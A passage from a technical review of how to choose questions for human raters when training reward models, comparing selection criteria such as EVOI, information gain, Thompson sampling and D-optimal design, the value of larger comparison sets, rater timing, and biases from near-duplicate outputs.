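Developers may prefer information gain because they can't always list their decisions in advance. Suppose that the developer in the example later uses the same reward model to improve a weaker chatbot, which can write only the rude answer and the off-topic one. Knowing which of these a rater minds less now raises expected utility from 1 to 2, while comparing the two good answers doesn't raise it at all. If more than 44% of the later decisions are of this kind, comparing the two poor answers is the better question even by EVOI. Sometimes researchers want to know the reward itself. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which mainly selects questions that help a system act well, recommends information gain on the reward for studies of animal behaviour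 or human preferences. It notes that this may mean asking about situations that the system already knows to avoid.

EVOI is therefore the better criterion when the developer can say, even roughly, what the judgements are for. A probability distribution over later uses is enough, since a question's EVOI can then be averaged over those uses. Information gain is safer when the uses are unknown, but it also makes an assumption about them, which is that every bit is equally valuable.

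### Thompson sampling and regret

Thompson sampling makes no attempt to score questions. Like the sampling start for query iteration, it fills the set with outputs that would be best under randomly drawn values of w:

x_j = the output y outside the set with the highest u(y; w_j), where w_j is drawn from P(w).

Thompson sampling was originally designed to limit the utility lost while a system is still learning. It shows an output often if that output is probably the best, and occasionally if it might be. In the example with four answers, it always shows the concise and the detailed answer, as EVOI does, because no plausible rater would prefer a poor one. It also takes very little compute. But it doesn't account for how the outputs work together as a question, which can make the recommendations worse. The simulation with 10,000 items also included questions that combined a set with a query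 about an attribute. For these questions, searching for sets with a high score, based partly on EVOI, gave recommendations 10–15% better on a standard ranking measure than Thompson sampling, although Thompson sampling did well in the first few questions.

Minimax regret needs no probabilities, which makes it a possible safeguard when the belief is wrong. Let W contain every w that is still consistent with the rater's answers. The most that the system could lose by recommending x is

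MR(x) = max_{w in W} max_y [u(y; w) − u(x; w)],

and it recommends the output for which this number is smallest. To choose a question, it can show that output next to its strongest challenger, the y that produces the largest loss.

Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, combine this rule with a probabilistic belief. They replace the worst case over w by an average, so that the expected regret of recommending x when y was available is

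R(x, y) = Σ_w P(w) max{0, u(y; w) − u(x; w)}.

The system finds the x whose largest expected regret is smallest and asks the rater to compare it with the y that maximises R(x, y). Bourdache and colleagues present this as an alternative to EVOI, but for raters who choose without error the two are closely related. Since max{0, u(y; w) − u(x; w)} equals max{u(x; w), u(y; w)} − u(x; w),

R(x, y) = EUS({x, y}) − EU(x).

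The strongest challenger is therefore the output that the greedy method would add to x. In the brevity-and-detail example with two rater types, both methods can choose the pair {x2, x4}. They differ only in how they choose the first output. The regret version is practical for large problems because it can be calculated without listing the options. Bourdache and colleagues do this by integer programming for problems with about 2⁹⁹ possible solutions.

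### Optimal design for lists

Most work on reward models applies these criteria to pairs. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, extended D-optimal design to longer lists. Each prompt comes with a fixed list of K answers, and a rater who receives a prompt ranks all of them. The system decides how often to show each list. If list i receives a share q_i of the judgements, the information matrix is

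M(q) = Σ_i q_i Σ_{pairs in list i} z zᵀ,

and the design chooses the shares that maximise log det M(q). This leaves out the factor p(1 − p), which depends on the unknown weights. The result is a design that developers can calculate before any rater starts work, so many raters can work in parallel.

Mukherjee and colleagues proved that the same shares also minimise the largest prediction error on any list, measured by

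max_i Σ_{pairs in list i} zᵀ M(q)⁻¹ z.

At the optimum, this quantity equals d, the number of features. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved this for single measurements in 1960, and the result extends to lists. An optimal design needs at most d(d + 1)/2 lists, so with 36 features, 666 lists are enough, however many prompts the developer has.

In a small example adapted from the paper, there are 2,000 prompts with two answers each. The answers differ only in accuracy on 1,999 of the prompts and only in humour on the remaining one. A developer who picks prompts at random and collects 1,000 judgements will probably never ask about humour. The D-optimal design gives half of all judgements to the humour prompt, because it protects against the worst error on any prompt. A design that minimised the average error over the 2,000 prompts would give it about 2%. Half is far too much if the reward model will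 only score a similar mix of prompts, but it could be sensible if the developer plans to use the model to train an AI to write comedy.

In tests, the D-optimal design needed fewer judgements than competing methods to reach the same ranking error. On 2,000 questions from Nectar, a dataset of answers by several language models, it needed 150 rankings of five answers, compared with 500 for the best competing method. On pairs from a dataset by Anthropic, it needed 300 judgements, compared with 1,000 for the closest competitors. Both tests simulated raters with the Plackett–Luce model, the same model the system used to learn.

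The lists in this work are fixed, so the design chooses only the prompts. In *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to choosing which K outputs to show from a larger pool. With 100 answers and sets of ten, there are about 17 trillion possible sets, so their algorithm, DopeWolfe, draws a random sample of sets in each round, up to 100,000 in the largest tests. It then gives more weight to the sampled set that would increase log det M the fastest. It scores each set quickly by adding up the values zᵀM⁻¹z for its pairs, which it calculates once per round and stores.

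Thekumparampil and colleagues found that DopeWolfe ordered answers more accurately than random selection at every set size they tried. They used two search datasets that include full rankings of 100 answers to a question. Computing a design for sets of three took about 27 minutes with 1,000 rounds, though 100 rounds were usually enough. But the stored rankings contained no rater errors, and the method assumes that a rater ranks the whole set, even when it has ten members. It also ignores the quality of the outputs, so it could easily choose ten very different poor answers, most of which EUS would leave out.

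Liu and colleagues use D-optimal design to select a comparison and a rater together, since the same question is more informative when a more reliable person answers it.

### What recent comparisons found

Three recent studies test selection rules against one another. All of them select pairs, and only one trained its models on human choices.

That study is Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. They argue that D-optimal design is aimed at the wrong target, because it reduces uncertainty about utilities even where the preferred output is already clear. Suppose the estimated difference in utility between two outputs is 3, give or take 2. The uncertainty is large, but the first output is almost certainly better. If the estimate is 0.2, give or take 0.5, the uncertainty is smaller but the order is still open. Zhao and Jun therefore select the pair with the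 largest value of

margin of error − |estimated difference in utility|,

which is −1 in the first case and 0.3 in the second.

In theory, Zhao and Jun's rule can need far fewer judgements than one based only on the margin of error. With d unrelated comparisons, one with a small difference ε and the rest with a difference of 1, their rule needs about d + 1/ε² judgements to order every pair correctly, while the other needs on the order of d/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is 200 judgements instead of 10,000. But half of those 200 go to the pair where choosing the worse output loses only 0.1. Zhao and Jun accept this because they want a reward model to order all outputs correctly, including the second- and third-best. A developer who only needs the best output would value those judgements much less.

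Zhao and Jun's experiments fit this interpretation. On Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, their rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than five alternatives, averaged over 50 runs. D-optimal design did well at first but improved slowly. They also used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight new answers to each of 1,000 prompts, with two other reward models as judges. Their rule again did best, but its lead over D-optimal design was smaller than over some other methods, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

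Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated comparisons among 100 items with fixed hidden values. Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, runs in rounds like a chess tournament and favours pairs with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that the first item wins. Random pairs with a Bradley–Terry fit needed more than 17,500 comparisons to recover the hidden values better than Swiss InfoGain did with fewer than 2,500, a saving of about 86%. (Elsewhere the paper puts the method's budget at around 550 comparisons.)

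Although p(1 − p) is called information gain, it only approximates how unpredictable the answer is, and doesn't subtract the part due to the rater's noise. Two items whose values are equal and already well known therefore get the highest possible score, even though comparing them would provide no new information. The items also have no features, so the simulation can't show whether the chosen pairs would help a reward model score new outputs.

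In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test on language models. For each of roughly 60,000 prompts, 30 models wrote candidate answers, a selection rule chose two, and a large language model judged them. An ensemble of reward models supplied the uncertainty estimates. The researchers then used these pairs to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and, separately, to train a new reward model. Six of the nine rules show the pattern. The numbers are gains over the base model, averaged over four benchmarks for the fine-tuned model and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

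| Rule | Pair it selects | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain win probability | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | The best answer under each of two draws | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | The best answer under one draw, the worst under another | +0.127 | +0.312 |
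| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | Answers from a large and a small model of one family | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for fine-tuned models and 0.02 for reward models as noise. By that standard, InfoMax, which selects for uncertainty, was about as good as random selection for the reward model but clearly worse for fine-tuning. Double Thompson sampling was worse than random on both. It found strong answers, as it was designed to, but compared them with each other, which gave the models little contrast to learn from. The two rules that selected for large gaps did well on both tests. The model fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs outperformed models trained on 60,000 randomly selected pairs.

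These results seem to contradict every criterion based on information, since a judge's answer is most predictable when the gap is large. The fine-tuning method explains much of this. DPO raises the probability of the chosen text and lowers that of the rejected one without maintaining any belief about the judge's tastes, so a pair can be useful even when the winner is obvious in advance. DeltaQwen assumes that the larger model's answer is better, so it doesn't use a judge. The EVOI of asking a question with a known answer is zero, yet DeltaQwen's pairs improved the fine-tuned model more than any other rule's did. Random selection and double Thompson sampling did much better with two alternatives to DPO, though only with large datasets.

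The reward-model results are harder to dismiss, because fitting a reward model is closer to learning preferences. Melikidze and colleagues did not test EUS, but EUS favours outputs that could each be some rater's favourite. It would therefore often pair two strong outputs, as double Thompson sampling does, and might do no better than random selection. This gives a developer who wants training data for a reward model some reason not to use EUS unchanged. The version of EVOI that values a question by the policy it leads to might avoid the problem, because it accounts for what a rater's answer implies about other outputs and prompts. None of these studies tested it.

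## How many judgements larger sets save

A developer who replaces pairs with sets of four can usually ask fewer questions, but each question takes the rater longer. Whether the change helps depends on whether the developer most needs to reduce the number of questions, the number of outputs raters read, or rater time. Larger sets reduce reading much less than they reduce questions, unless raters rank the outputs instead of just picking the best.

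### The limit on what one answer can reveal

A pick from k outputs has k possible values, so it carries at most log₂ k bits of information. It reaches that limit only if the rater never errs and the system assigns every output in the set the same probability of being picked. Ranking the whole set amounts to picking the best output, then the best of the rest, and so on, which raises the limit to log₂(k!) bits.

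| Outputs in the set | Pick, bits | Pick, bits per output read | Ranking, bits | Ranking, bits per output read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.53 | 2.58 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 4.58 | 1.15 |
| 6 | 2.58 | 0.43 | 9.49 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.33 | 21.79 | 2.18 |

A pick gives at most log₂ k / k bits per output read, which is highest at k = e (about 2.72). Sets of three are therefore the most efficient to read, but only 6% better than pairs, and sets of four are no better than pairs. For rankings, the limit per output keeps rising with set size, because a rater who has read the outputs can put them in order without reading anything more.

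Suppose a pool holds 100 outputs, each equally likely to be the rater's favourite, and the system can always find a set whose outputs split the remaining possibilities evenly. Finding the favourite then takes seven pairs, five sets of three, four sets of four or three sets of six. Moving from pairs to sets of six cuts the number of questions by more than half but raises the number of outputs read from 14 to 18.

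This example assumes that a rater's opinion of one output strongly predicts their opinions of the others. If it doesn't predict them at all, the system has to show every output at least once. It can run a knockout in which the winner of each set goes into the next, so each pick from a set of k eliminates k − 1 outputs. Finding the favourite among 100 then takes 99 pairs, 33 sets of four or 20 sets of six, and the rater reads 198, 132 or 119 outputs. Larger sets reduce the reading here because the current winner reappears less often, but never by more than half.

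### Errors lower the limit, especially for large sets

Real raters make mistakes, and a larger set gives them more wrong outputs to pick. Suppose each of k outputs is equally likely to be the favourite, the other k − 1 are all worth the same, and the rater follows the logistic model. If the favourite is worth g/γ more than the rest, the rater picks it with probability exp(g) / (exp(g) + k − 1). The next table gives the information gain from one pick for two values of g. With only two outputs, the rater picks the wrong one 12% of the time at the smaller g and 2% of the time at the larger.

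| Outputs in the set | Picks the favourite, g = 2 | Bits, g = 2 | Picks the favourite, g = 4 | Bits, g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 | 98% | 0.87 |
| 3 | 79% | 0.62 | 96% | 1.33 |
| 4 | 71% | 0.68 | 95% | 1.62 |
| 6 | 60% | 0.67 | 92% | 1.97 |
| 10 | 45% | 0.59 | 86% | 2.29 |

At g = 2, a pick from ten outputs carries less information than a pick from three, and pairs give the most information per output read. At g = 4, a pick carries more information as the set grows, up to ten outputs, but sets of three give the most per output read.

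When g is very small, the information gain is proportional to g²(k − 1)/k², which is highest at k = 2, so even a developer who cares only about the number of questions should then use pairs. The largest possible loss from logistic errors grows with set size for the same reason.

### What the simulations found

Viappiani and Boutilier varied the set size in their tests on 187 student rentals. In one group of tests, they chose questions by minimax regret and simulated users who made no errors.

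| Outputs per question | Questions until the recommendation was provably best | Outputs shown | Questions until it was actually best | Outputs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 35 | 105 | about 25 | 75 |
| 5 | about 20 | 100 | about 10 | 50 |

The recommendation is provably best when minimax regret reaches zero, which means that no utility function consistent with the answers favours a different rental. With sets of five, the system reached that point after 43% fewer questions but almost the same amount of reading. We'd expect roughly this from counting inequalities, since 35 picks from sets of three give 70 and 20 picks from sets of five give 80. The system usually recommended the best rental well before it could prove that the choice was best, and sets of five also cut the reading needed to reach that recommendation by a third.

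How the system chooses items for the set also matters. A rule that showed the three rentals with the lowest individual regret needed about 50 questions to reach zero minimax regret and did no better than random sets for the first 35.

Their Bayesian tests suggest a larger benefit from a third output. The system found the best rental after roughly 10 to 15 questions with error-free users and pairs, and after about five with sets of three at γ = 20. These were separate tests with only 20 to 30 simulated users each, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

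Astudillo and colleagues compared sets of two and four on six design problems, including a car cab with seven adjustable features and a choice among 100 kinds of sushi. With sets of four, their rule qEUBO reached a given level of regret after fewer questions on every problem, and three competing rules improved by less. Going from four outputs to six helped less, and less consistently. The maximum information from one choice follows a similar pattern, rising from 1 bit for pairs to 2 bits for sets of four, but only to 2.58 bits for sets of six.

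According to Astudillo and colleagues, Siivola and colleagues (2021) found only a marginal benefit from sets larger than two. The 2021 study used rules borrowed from ordinary Bayesian optimisation, including expected improvement, which can get stuck, so the choice of rule may explain part of the disagreement. Some of the gain in the newer study could also come from its starting data. Each run began with randomly chosen sets of the size being tested (24 of them for a problem with six features), so runs with sets of four began with more information.

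All the raters in these tests were simulated, and they answered by the formula the system assumed, or one very close to it. They also didn't get tired of reading six outputs. The results therefore show how many judgements larger sets can save if people compare six options as carefully as two.

### Why worst-case theory finds no saving from picks

Theoretical work on the same problem reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, considered a system that must find a near-best output among n, with a probability of failure of at most δ. An output counts as near-best if, in a pair with the best one, the rater picks it with a probability greater than 1/2 − ε. Raters follow the logistic model, and nothing is known about the outputs in advance. If raters only pick a winner, any method needs on the order of

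(n/ε²) ln(1/δ)

questions in the worst case. The size of the set doesn't appear in this formula, so sets of ten need about as many questions as pairs, and five times as much reading.

IIA helps to explain this result. Suppose the goal is to compare every other output with one reference output b. A pick from a set of k outputs that includes b helps to compare b with another output i in the set only if the rater picks one of those two, and the odds between them are then the same as in a pair. If all k outputs are nearly equal, this happens with probability 2/k for each i. One pick therefore gives 2(k − 1)/k useful comparisons on average, which is 1 for a pair, 1.5 for a set of four and always less than 2.

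The situation changes if b is a clear favourite. Raters then pick it almost every time, and each pick shows that b beat all k − 1 of the others. A follow-up by the same researchers, Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, makes this precise. Let θ_i = exp(γu_i), scaled so that the best output has θ = 1, and let Θ_k be the sum of the k largest values. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of questions needed to find the best output is then proportional to

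(Θ_k / k) Σ_i 1/(1 − θ_i)²,

where the sum covers all the other outputs. Only Θ_k / k depends on the size of the set. If every other output has θ = 0.01, it falls from 0.505 for pairs to 0.109 for sets of ten, so the larger sets need 4.6 times fewer questions. If every other output has θ = 0.99, it hardly changes (0.995 and 0.991).

Each question shows k outputs, so the total reading is proportional to Θ_k, which never falls as the set gets larger. Sets of ten take about as much reading as pairs when there is a clear favourite, and five times as much when all the outputs are close. By this measure, larger sets never save reading, except through constant factors that the theory leaves out, such as the saving of up to half in the knockout example.

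If raters rank their m favourites from each set instead of picking only the best one, the worst-case number of questions falls by a factor of about m. Ranking a whole set of ten would therefore take roughly a tenth as many questions in the worst case.

The simulations and the worst-case theorem are compatible because they concern different problems. In the theorem, each output has its own unknown utility, so 100 outputs mean 100 unknowns. A Bayesian system with a utility function u(x; w) may need to learn only a few weights, and each answer then gives information about every output in the pool. The theorem also requires the system to distinguish between outputs that are almost tied, however little the rater would lose by getting the second-best one, while EVOI gives such distinctions almost no weight.

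The selection of sets also matters, because a set with a high EUS usually contains a clear favourite for each type of rater, which keeps Θ low. In the example with two rater types and γ = 10, the sum is almost exactly 1 for the best pair, {x1, x4}, and 1.37 for the two compromises. A system that selects its sets well can therefore make the problem easier than the worst case, at least at the start of a session. Later, when only similar outputs remain, picks from larger sets should lose much of their advantage.

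### A ranking is worth less than its pairs

InstructGPT's developers collected rankings of up to nine outputs. They split each ranking of K outputs into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and trained the reward model on those, so a ranking of nine became 36 comparisons. A ranking of nine carries at most 18.5 bits, while 36 separate comparisons could carry up to 36, because some pairs in a ranking follow from others. Once a rater has put A above B and B above C, the comparison of A with C adds no information.

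This overlap matters for a system that maintains a belief about the rater. Suppose two types of rater are equally likely, and γ = 1. One type values outputs A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, and the other at 0, 1 and 2. The rater ranks them A, B, C. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of picks, the first type is e³, or about 20, times as likely as the second to give this ranking. If the system treats the ranking as three independent pairs, it calculates a ratio of e⁴, or about 55, and gives the first type a probability of 98% instead of 95%. The error from one ranking is small, but it compounds over many, and an overconfident system may stop asking too early.

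Splitting is less of a problem when fitting a reward model. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied rewards that are linear in known features and raters who follow the Plackett–Luce model. They proved that splitting the ranking and fitting it whole both converge on the true weights. With enough data, fitting the whole ranking gives more precise estimates because it uses the ranking's correct probability.

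Zhu and colleagues' guarantees for limited data seem to favour splitting, because the bound on the squared error grows with K⁴ for the full ranking but has no such factor for the split version. They think this reflects a loose proof, not a real disadvantage. A developer can't use either bound to work out how many prompts a ranking of nine saves compared with a ranking of four. But since the full-ranking formula uses the same data and takes no extra rater time, there is little reason to split rankings when the Plackett–Luce model describes the raters well.

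### Picking the best of N to train a reward model

Many developers now build preference pairs by generating N outputs, having a judge pick the best, and pairing it with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) tested how N affects the reward model trained on these pairs. The test used prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, outputs from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and an existing reward model as the judge. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2.

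Larger sets therefore reduced the number of judgements by three quarters. But they needed 32,768 outputs where the pairs needed 16,384, so a human judge would have had twice as much to read. Pukdee and colleagues argue that the extra work for the judge can be modest, partly because a knockout tournament finds the best of N with at most log₂ N comparisons. But log₂ N is the number of rounds, and a four-round tournament among 16 outputs takes 15 comparisons, so 2,048 tournaments would take 30,720. Larger sets do save work when a person can spot the best of 16 images at a glance, but it is doubtful that they would if the person had to read 16 essays.

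The benefit of a large N also shrinks as data accumulate. Let F(y) be the share of the model's outputs that are no better than y. In the simplest version of the theory, where the rejected output is drawn independently, the learned difference in reward between a better output y and a worse one y′ is roughly

N ln(F(y) / F(y′)).

The gap between the two outputs grows with N, so a small error in the estimate is less likely to reverse their order. But the winning outputs also become more alike. An output from the top 10% wins 19% of the time when N = 2 and 81% of the time when N = 16, so with large sets the data contain few comparisons between mediocre outputs. In a test with artificial data, pairs did as well as or better than larger sets once there were at least 8,192 judgements. With 131,072 judgements, pairs were up to 10% more accurate than sets of eight. In the UltraFeedback test, pairs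 did not overtake larger sets, but the advantage of large sets disappeared as the data grew.

Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when judgements are scarce and a small N when generating outputs is the main constraint. Their results probably understate how much can be learned from a pick from a large set, because the training data keep only one of the losing outputs. A pick from 16 outputs implies that the chosen one is better than each of the other 15, and the logistic choice model could use all 15 comparisons.

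### How long people take

To find the cost of different questions, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation*, timed 408 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers ranked New York hotels described by four numbers: guest rating, price, and travel times to Times Square and the nearest airport. In one experiment, 202 workers ranked whole sets of two to ten hotels. In the other, 206 workers saw ten hotels and ranked only their favourites, from the top one to all ten. Straight lines fitted to the average times gave

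- 5.33k seconds to rank all the hotels in a set of k
- 32.25 + 1.38m seconds to rank the top m out of ten.

The next table combines these times with the limits on information.

| Question | Seconds | Most bits possible | Most bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two hotels | 11 | 1 | 5.6 |
| Pick the best of ten | 34 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| Rank four | 21 | 4.6 | 12.9 |
| Rank ten | 46–53 | 21.8 | 25–28 |

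(The range for ranking ten reflects a small disagreement between the two experiments.)

Picking the best of ten was hardly more efficient than comparing two, even for raters who never made mistakes. Ranking all ten took only about 12 seconds longer than picking the best, presumably because reading the descriptions took most of the time.

Zhao and colleagues then simulated a system with a budget of $0.90 that could request a comparison of two options, the best of ten or a full ranking of ten. It chose each question to maximize expected information gain per dollar. With D-optimality as the measure of information, it almost always requested a full ranking. Another measure, which focuses on the least certain comparison, led to a mixture of rankings and pairs early on and reached a given accuracy with at least 20% less money than choosing questions at random. None of the systems that selected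 their questions requested the best of ten very often.

This is good evidence that rankings can be worth the extra time, but it probably overstates their advantage. Although the times came from people, the answers came from the Plackett–Luce model, in which a rater orders the ninth and tenth options as carefully as the first two. Real workers may well rush the bottom of the list. The criteria also count information about bad hotels that a recommender would never use.

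Hotels described by four numbers are also much quicker to read than most AI outputs. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* reports a rate of seven minutes for two long answers. At that rate, ten would take 35 minutes, and few people could keep all ten in mind. Zhu and colleagues limit their analysis to small sets for this reason, and cite advice to ask people about no more than seven options at once.

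The hotel experiment measured speed, not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether raters become less consistent as sets grow. In the earlier example with g = 4, a pick from four outputs carries 1.62 bits and a pick from two carries 0.87. If reading four outputs lowered a rater's γ by about 42%, the pick from four would also carry only 0.87 bits, and the two extra outputs would add no information. A developer can test for this by giving the same raters pairs and sets of four, repeating some of each after a few days, and estimating γ separately for the two sizes.

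### Choosing k

The time a question takes can be written as

C(k, m) = t₀ + k t_r + m t_p.

Here t₀ is the time needed to read the prompt and get started, t_r is the time to read one output, and t_p is the time to fill one place in the ranking. For a simple pick, m = 1. Following Zhao and colleagues, the developer then chooses the question with the highest ratio of expected value to cost,

max over S and m of value(S, m) / C(k, m), where k is the number of outputs in S.

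The value can be the information gain or, if the purpose is to make a recommendation, the EVOI with rater errors included. If the system generates new outputs for each question instead of using an existing pool, the developer should convert C into money and add the cost of generating k outputs.

The fixed time t₀ is the main reason to use larger sets when raters only pick. The next table assumes that each output takes 20 seconds to read and that making the pick takes no extra time. It uses the information gains calculated earlier to show the best set size for two prompts, one very short and one that takes a minute to read.

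| Raters | Best k, no fixed time | Best k, one minute of fixed time |
|---|---|---|
| Err in 12% of pairs (g = 2) | 2 | 3 |
| Err in 2% of pairs (g = 4) | 3 | 4 |

Sets of more than four are not the best choice in any of these cases. They would be if the outputs took much less time to read than the prompt, as when a rater studies a long document and then compares one-line summaries of it.

Information gain can still make an extra output look more useful than it is. In the example with three rater types, the best pair, {x1, x4}, gives 0.92 bits about the rater's type, and the best set of three, {x1, x3, x4}, gives 1.58, which is 73% more information for 50% more reading. But the EVOI rises only from 0.297 to 0.300 because balanced raters gain so little from the third output. A developer who wants a good recommendation should therefore show the pair.

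Both measures depend on the choice model, so they overstate the value of large sets if near-copies make IIA fail. They also score each question as if it were the last, although a rater may be able to judge two pairs in the time that one set of four takes. A fairer test is to simulate whole sessions at several set sizes, with the same total rater time for each, using error rates and reading times measured in a small pilot.

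## Near-duplicate outputs and raters who disagree

With sets of three or more outputs, a reward model can learn to prefer the wrong output no matter how many raters answer. This can happen when developers fit the logistic model, which assumes IIA, to pooled answers from raters who want different things. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) give an example in *RLHF and IIA* with two types of output, A and B. Suppose 60% of raters like only type A, 40% like only type B, and nobody makes mistakes. A rater who likes type A doesn't mind which A output they get.

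If each set contains two A outputs and one B output, the raters who like A divide evenly between the two. The outputs then receive 30%, 30% and 40% of the picks. The logistic model (here with γ = 1) can reproduce those shares only by scoring B higher:

u(B) − u(A) = ln(0.4 / 0.3) = ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29.

If the same raters see one output of each type, 60% pick A, and the model scores A higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Elections have the same problem when two similar candidates split the majority's vote.

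### When larger sets reverse the ranking

A system that samples its sets from a language model gets a different mix each time. Let p be the share of raters who like A, and let ζ be the probability that the language model writes an A output. Sets that contain only one type carry no information about A against B. Among sets of k outputs that contain both, the average share of A outputs is

F(ζ) = (ζ − ζ^k) / (1 − ζ^k − (1 − ζ)^k).

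If A and B had equal scores, the logistic model would predict that raters pick an A output with frequency F(ζ). They actually do so with frequency p. When p is below F(ζ), fitting the model lowers A's score below B's, so the reward model ranks B first. The next table uses a language model that writes type A outputs 80% of the time.

| Outputs in the set | F(0.8) | Ranking if 60% of raters like A |
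|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | A first |
| 3 | 0.60 | Tie |
| 4 | 0.66 | B first |
| 10 | 0.78 | B first |

With pairs, the threshold is 0.5 for any ζ, so training always favours the type of output that most raters prefer. As sets grow, the threshold approaches ζ, so large sets penalise a type of output for being common. Language models that already serve the majority well are therefore most at risk of being trained away from what it prefers. In simulations with p = 0.6 and ζ = 0.8, Xu and colleagues found that policies trained on enough pairs consistently produced type A, while policies trained on larger sets consistently produced type B. Ordinary RLHF and DPO both failed in this way.

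They also trained a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with a single prompt that asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 supplied concise answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, favoring an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30%. It picked a GPT-4 answer in about 70% of cases, whether the set contained one or three.

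After training on 800 pairs, the reward model chose the correct answer in about 70% of 1,000 test pairs. After training on 800 sets with one concise GPT-3.5 answer and three informative GPT-4 answers, it was right less than half the time, because it tended to score the concise answers higher. The logistic model predicts this, since each informative answer received about 23% of the picks and the concise one 30%. The experiment confirms that a trained network makes this mistake, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training data have this structure, because Xu and colleagues chose both the two types of rater and the three-to-one mix.

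They suggest, but did not test, that converting each pick into several pairs might be more robust. This would not fix their own example, because a pick of B from the set of three becomes two wins over A outputs, while a pick of an A output becomes only one win over B. In 100 picks, B wins 80 of these comparisons and loses 60, so B's score is still higher than A's by ln(4/3).

Full rankings do help, because raters who like A put both A outputs above B. If developers split the rankings into pairs, A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, as it should. Fitting the whole ranking with the Plackett–Luce model also puts A first, by ln 2. However, Plackett–Luce can overrate an option that has more copies in the set. If a set contains four A outputs and one B, and only 40% of raters like A, the fitted model still ranks A first, because each extra A output adds another stage at which those raters choose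 A over B. Splitting rankings into pairs is therefore safer when a set may contain near-copies and raters disagree, although fitting whole rankings is more precise when the model is right.

Near-duplicates can bias some training methods even when raters see only pairs. Inclusive learning, which Xu and colleagues also examine, uses a language model's output probabilities as its scores. If 60% of raters prefer any A output to any B output, each A output should be 1.5 times as probable as each B output. With 10 ways to write an A output and 100 ways to write a B output, type A gets a total probability of only 15 / (15 + 100), or 13%. Since there are usually more ways to write a long answer than a short one, Xu and colleagues expect this method to favour long answers.

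### What EUS does with copies

A system that chooses sets by EUS may avoid the problem, because it doesn't take whatever mix the language model produces. If raters choose without error, an exact copy of an output already in the set adds nothing to EUS, because it can't improve on a rater's favourite. The greedy method would include a copy only if no other output added anything either, in which case it could stop early. A reworded copy adds very little if, under the belief, both versions have nearly the same utility for every possible rater.

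But EUS can still split the majority's vote without using copies. Suppose 60% of raters want a detailed answer, and half of those raters slightly prefer bullet points while the other half slightly prefer paragraphs.

| Raters | Share | Bullet points | Paragraphs | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want detail, prefer bullet points | 30% | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Want detail, prefer paragraphs | 30% | 9 | 10 | 2 |
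| Want a short answer | 40% | 2 | 2 | 10 |

The best pair is the short answer and either detailed one, with an EUS of 9.7. Adding the other detailed answer raises EUS to 10, because the set then contains every rater's favourite. Raters again pick each detailed answer 30% of the time and the short answer 40%, so a pooled logistic model scores the short answer highest, even though its average utility is 5.2 and that of either detailed answer is 6.5. The set of three is a very good question for one rater, but pooling several raters' answers to it produces the wrong ranking if the model uses one utility function for all of them.

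Allowing for rater errors when choosing the set can also make the model overstate the value of a duplicate. Suppose every rater values A at 1 and B at 0, and γ = 1. The logistic model treats a copy of A as a separate option, so it predicts that the copy will attract some raters who would otherwise have picked B by mistake. But if raters notice that A and its copy are the same, they are still comparing one text with B and will make the same errors as before.

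| Set | EUS, logistic model | EUS, raters treat copies as one option |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| A twice and B | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| A ten times and B | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| A and B twice | 0.58 | 0.73 |

(If the errors were slips of the hand, extra copies of A really would help, because fewer of the places a rater might click by accident would hold B.)

Maximising the logistic score can even produce the set from the first example. Suppose 60% of raters value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. Adding a second copy of A raises the logistic EUS from 0.731 to 0.737 and the EPU by the same amount. A system that maximised either score would therefore choose two A outputs and one B. This is another reason to choose sets by error-free EUS, as qEUBO does.

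### One score for raters who disagree

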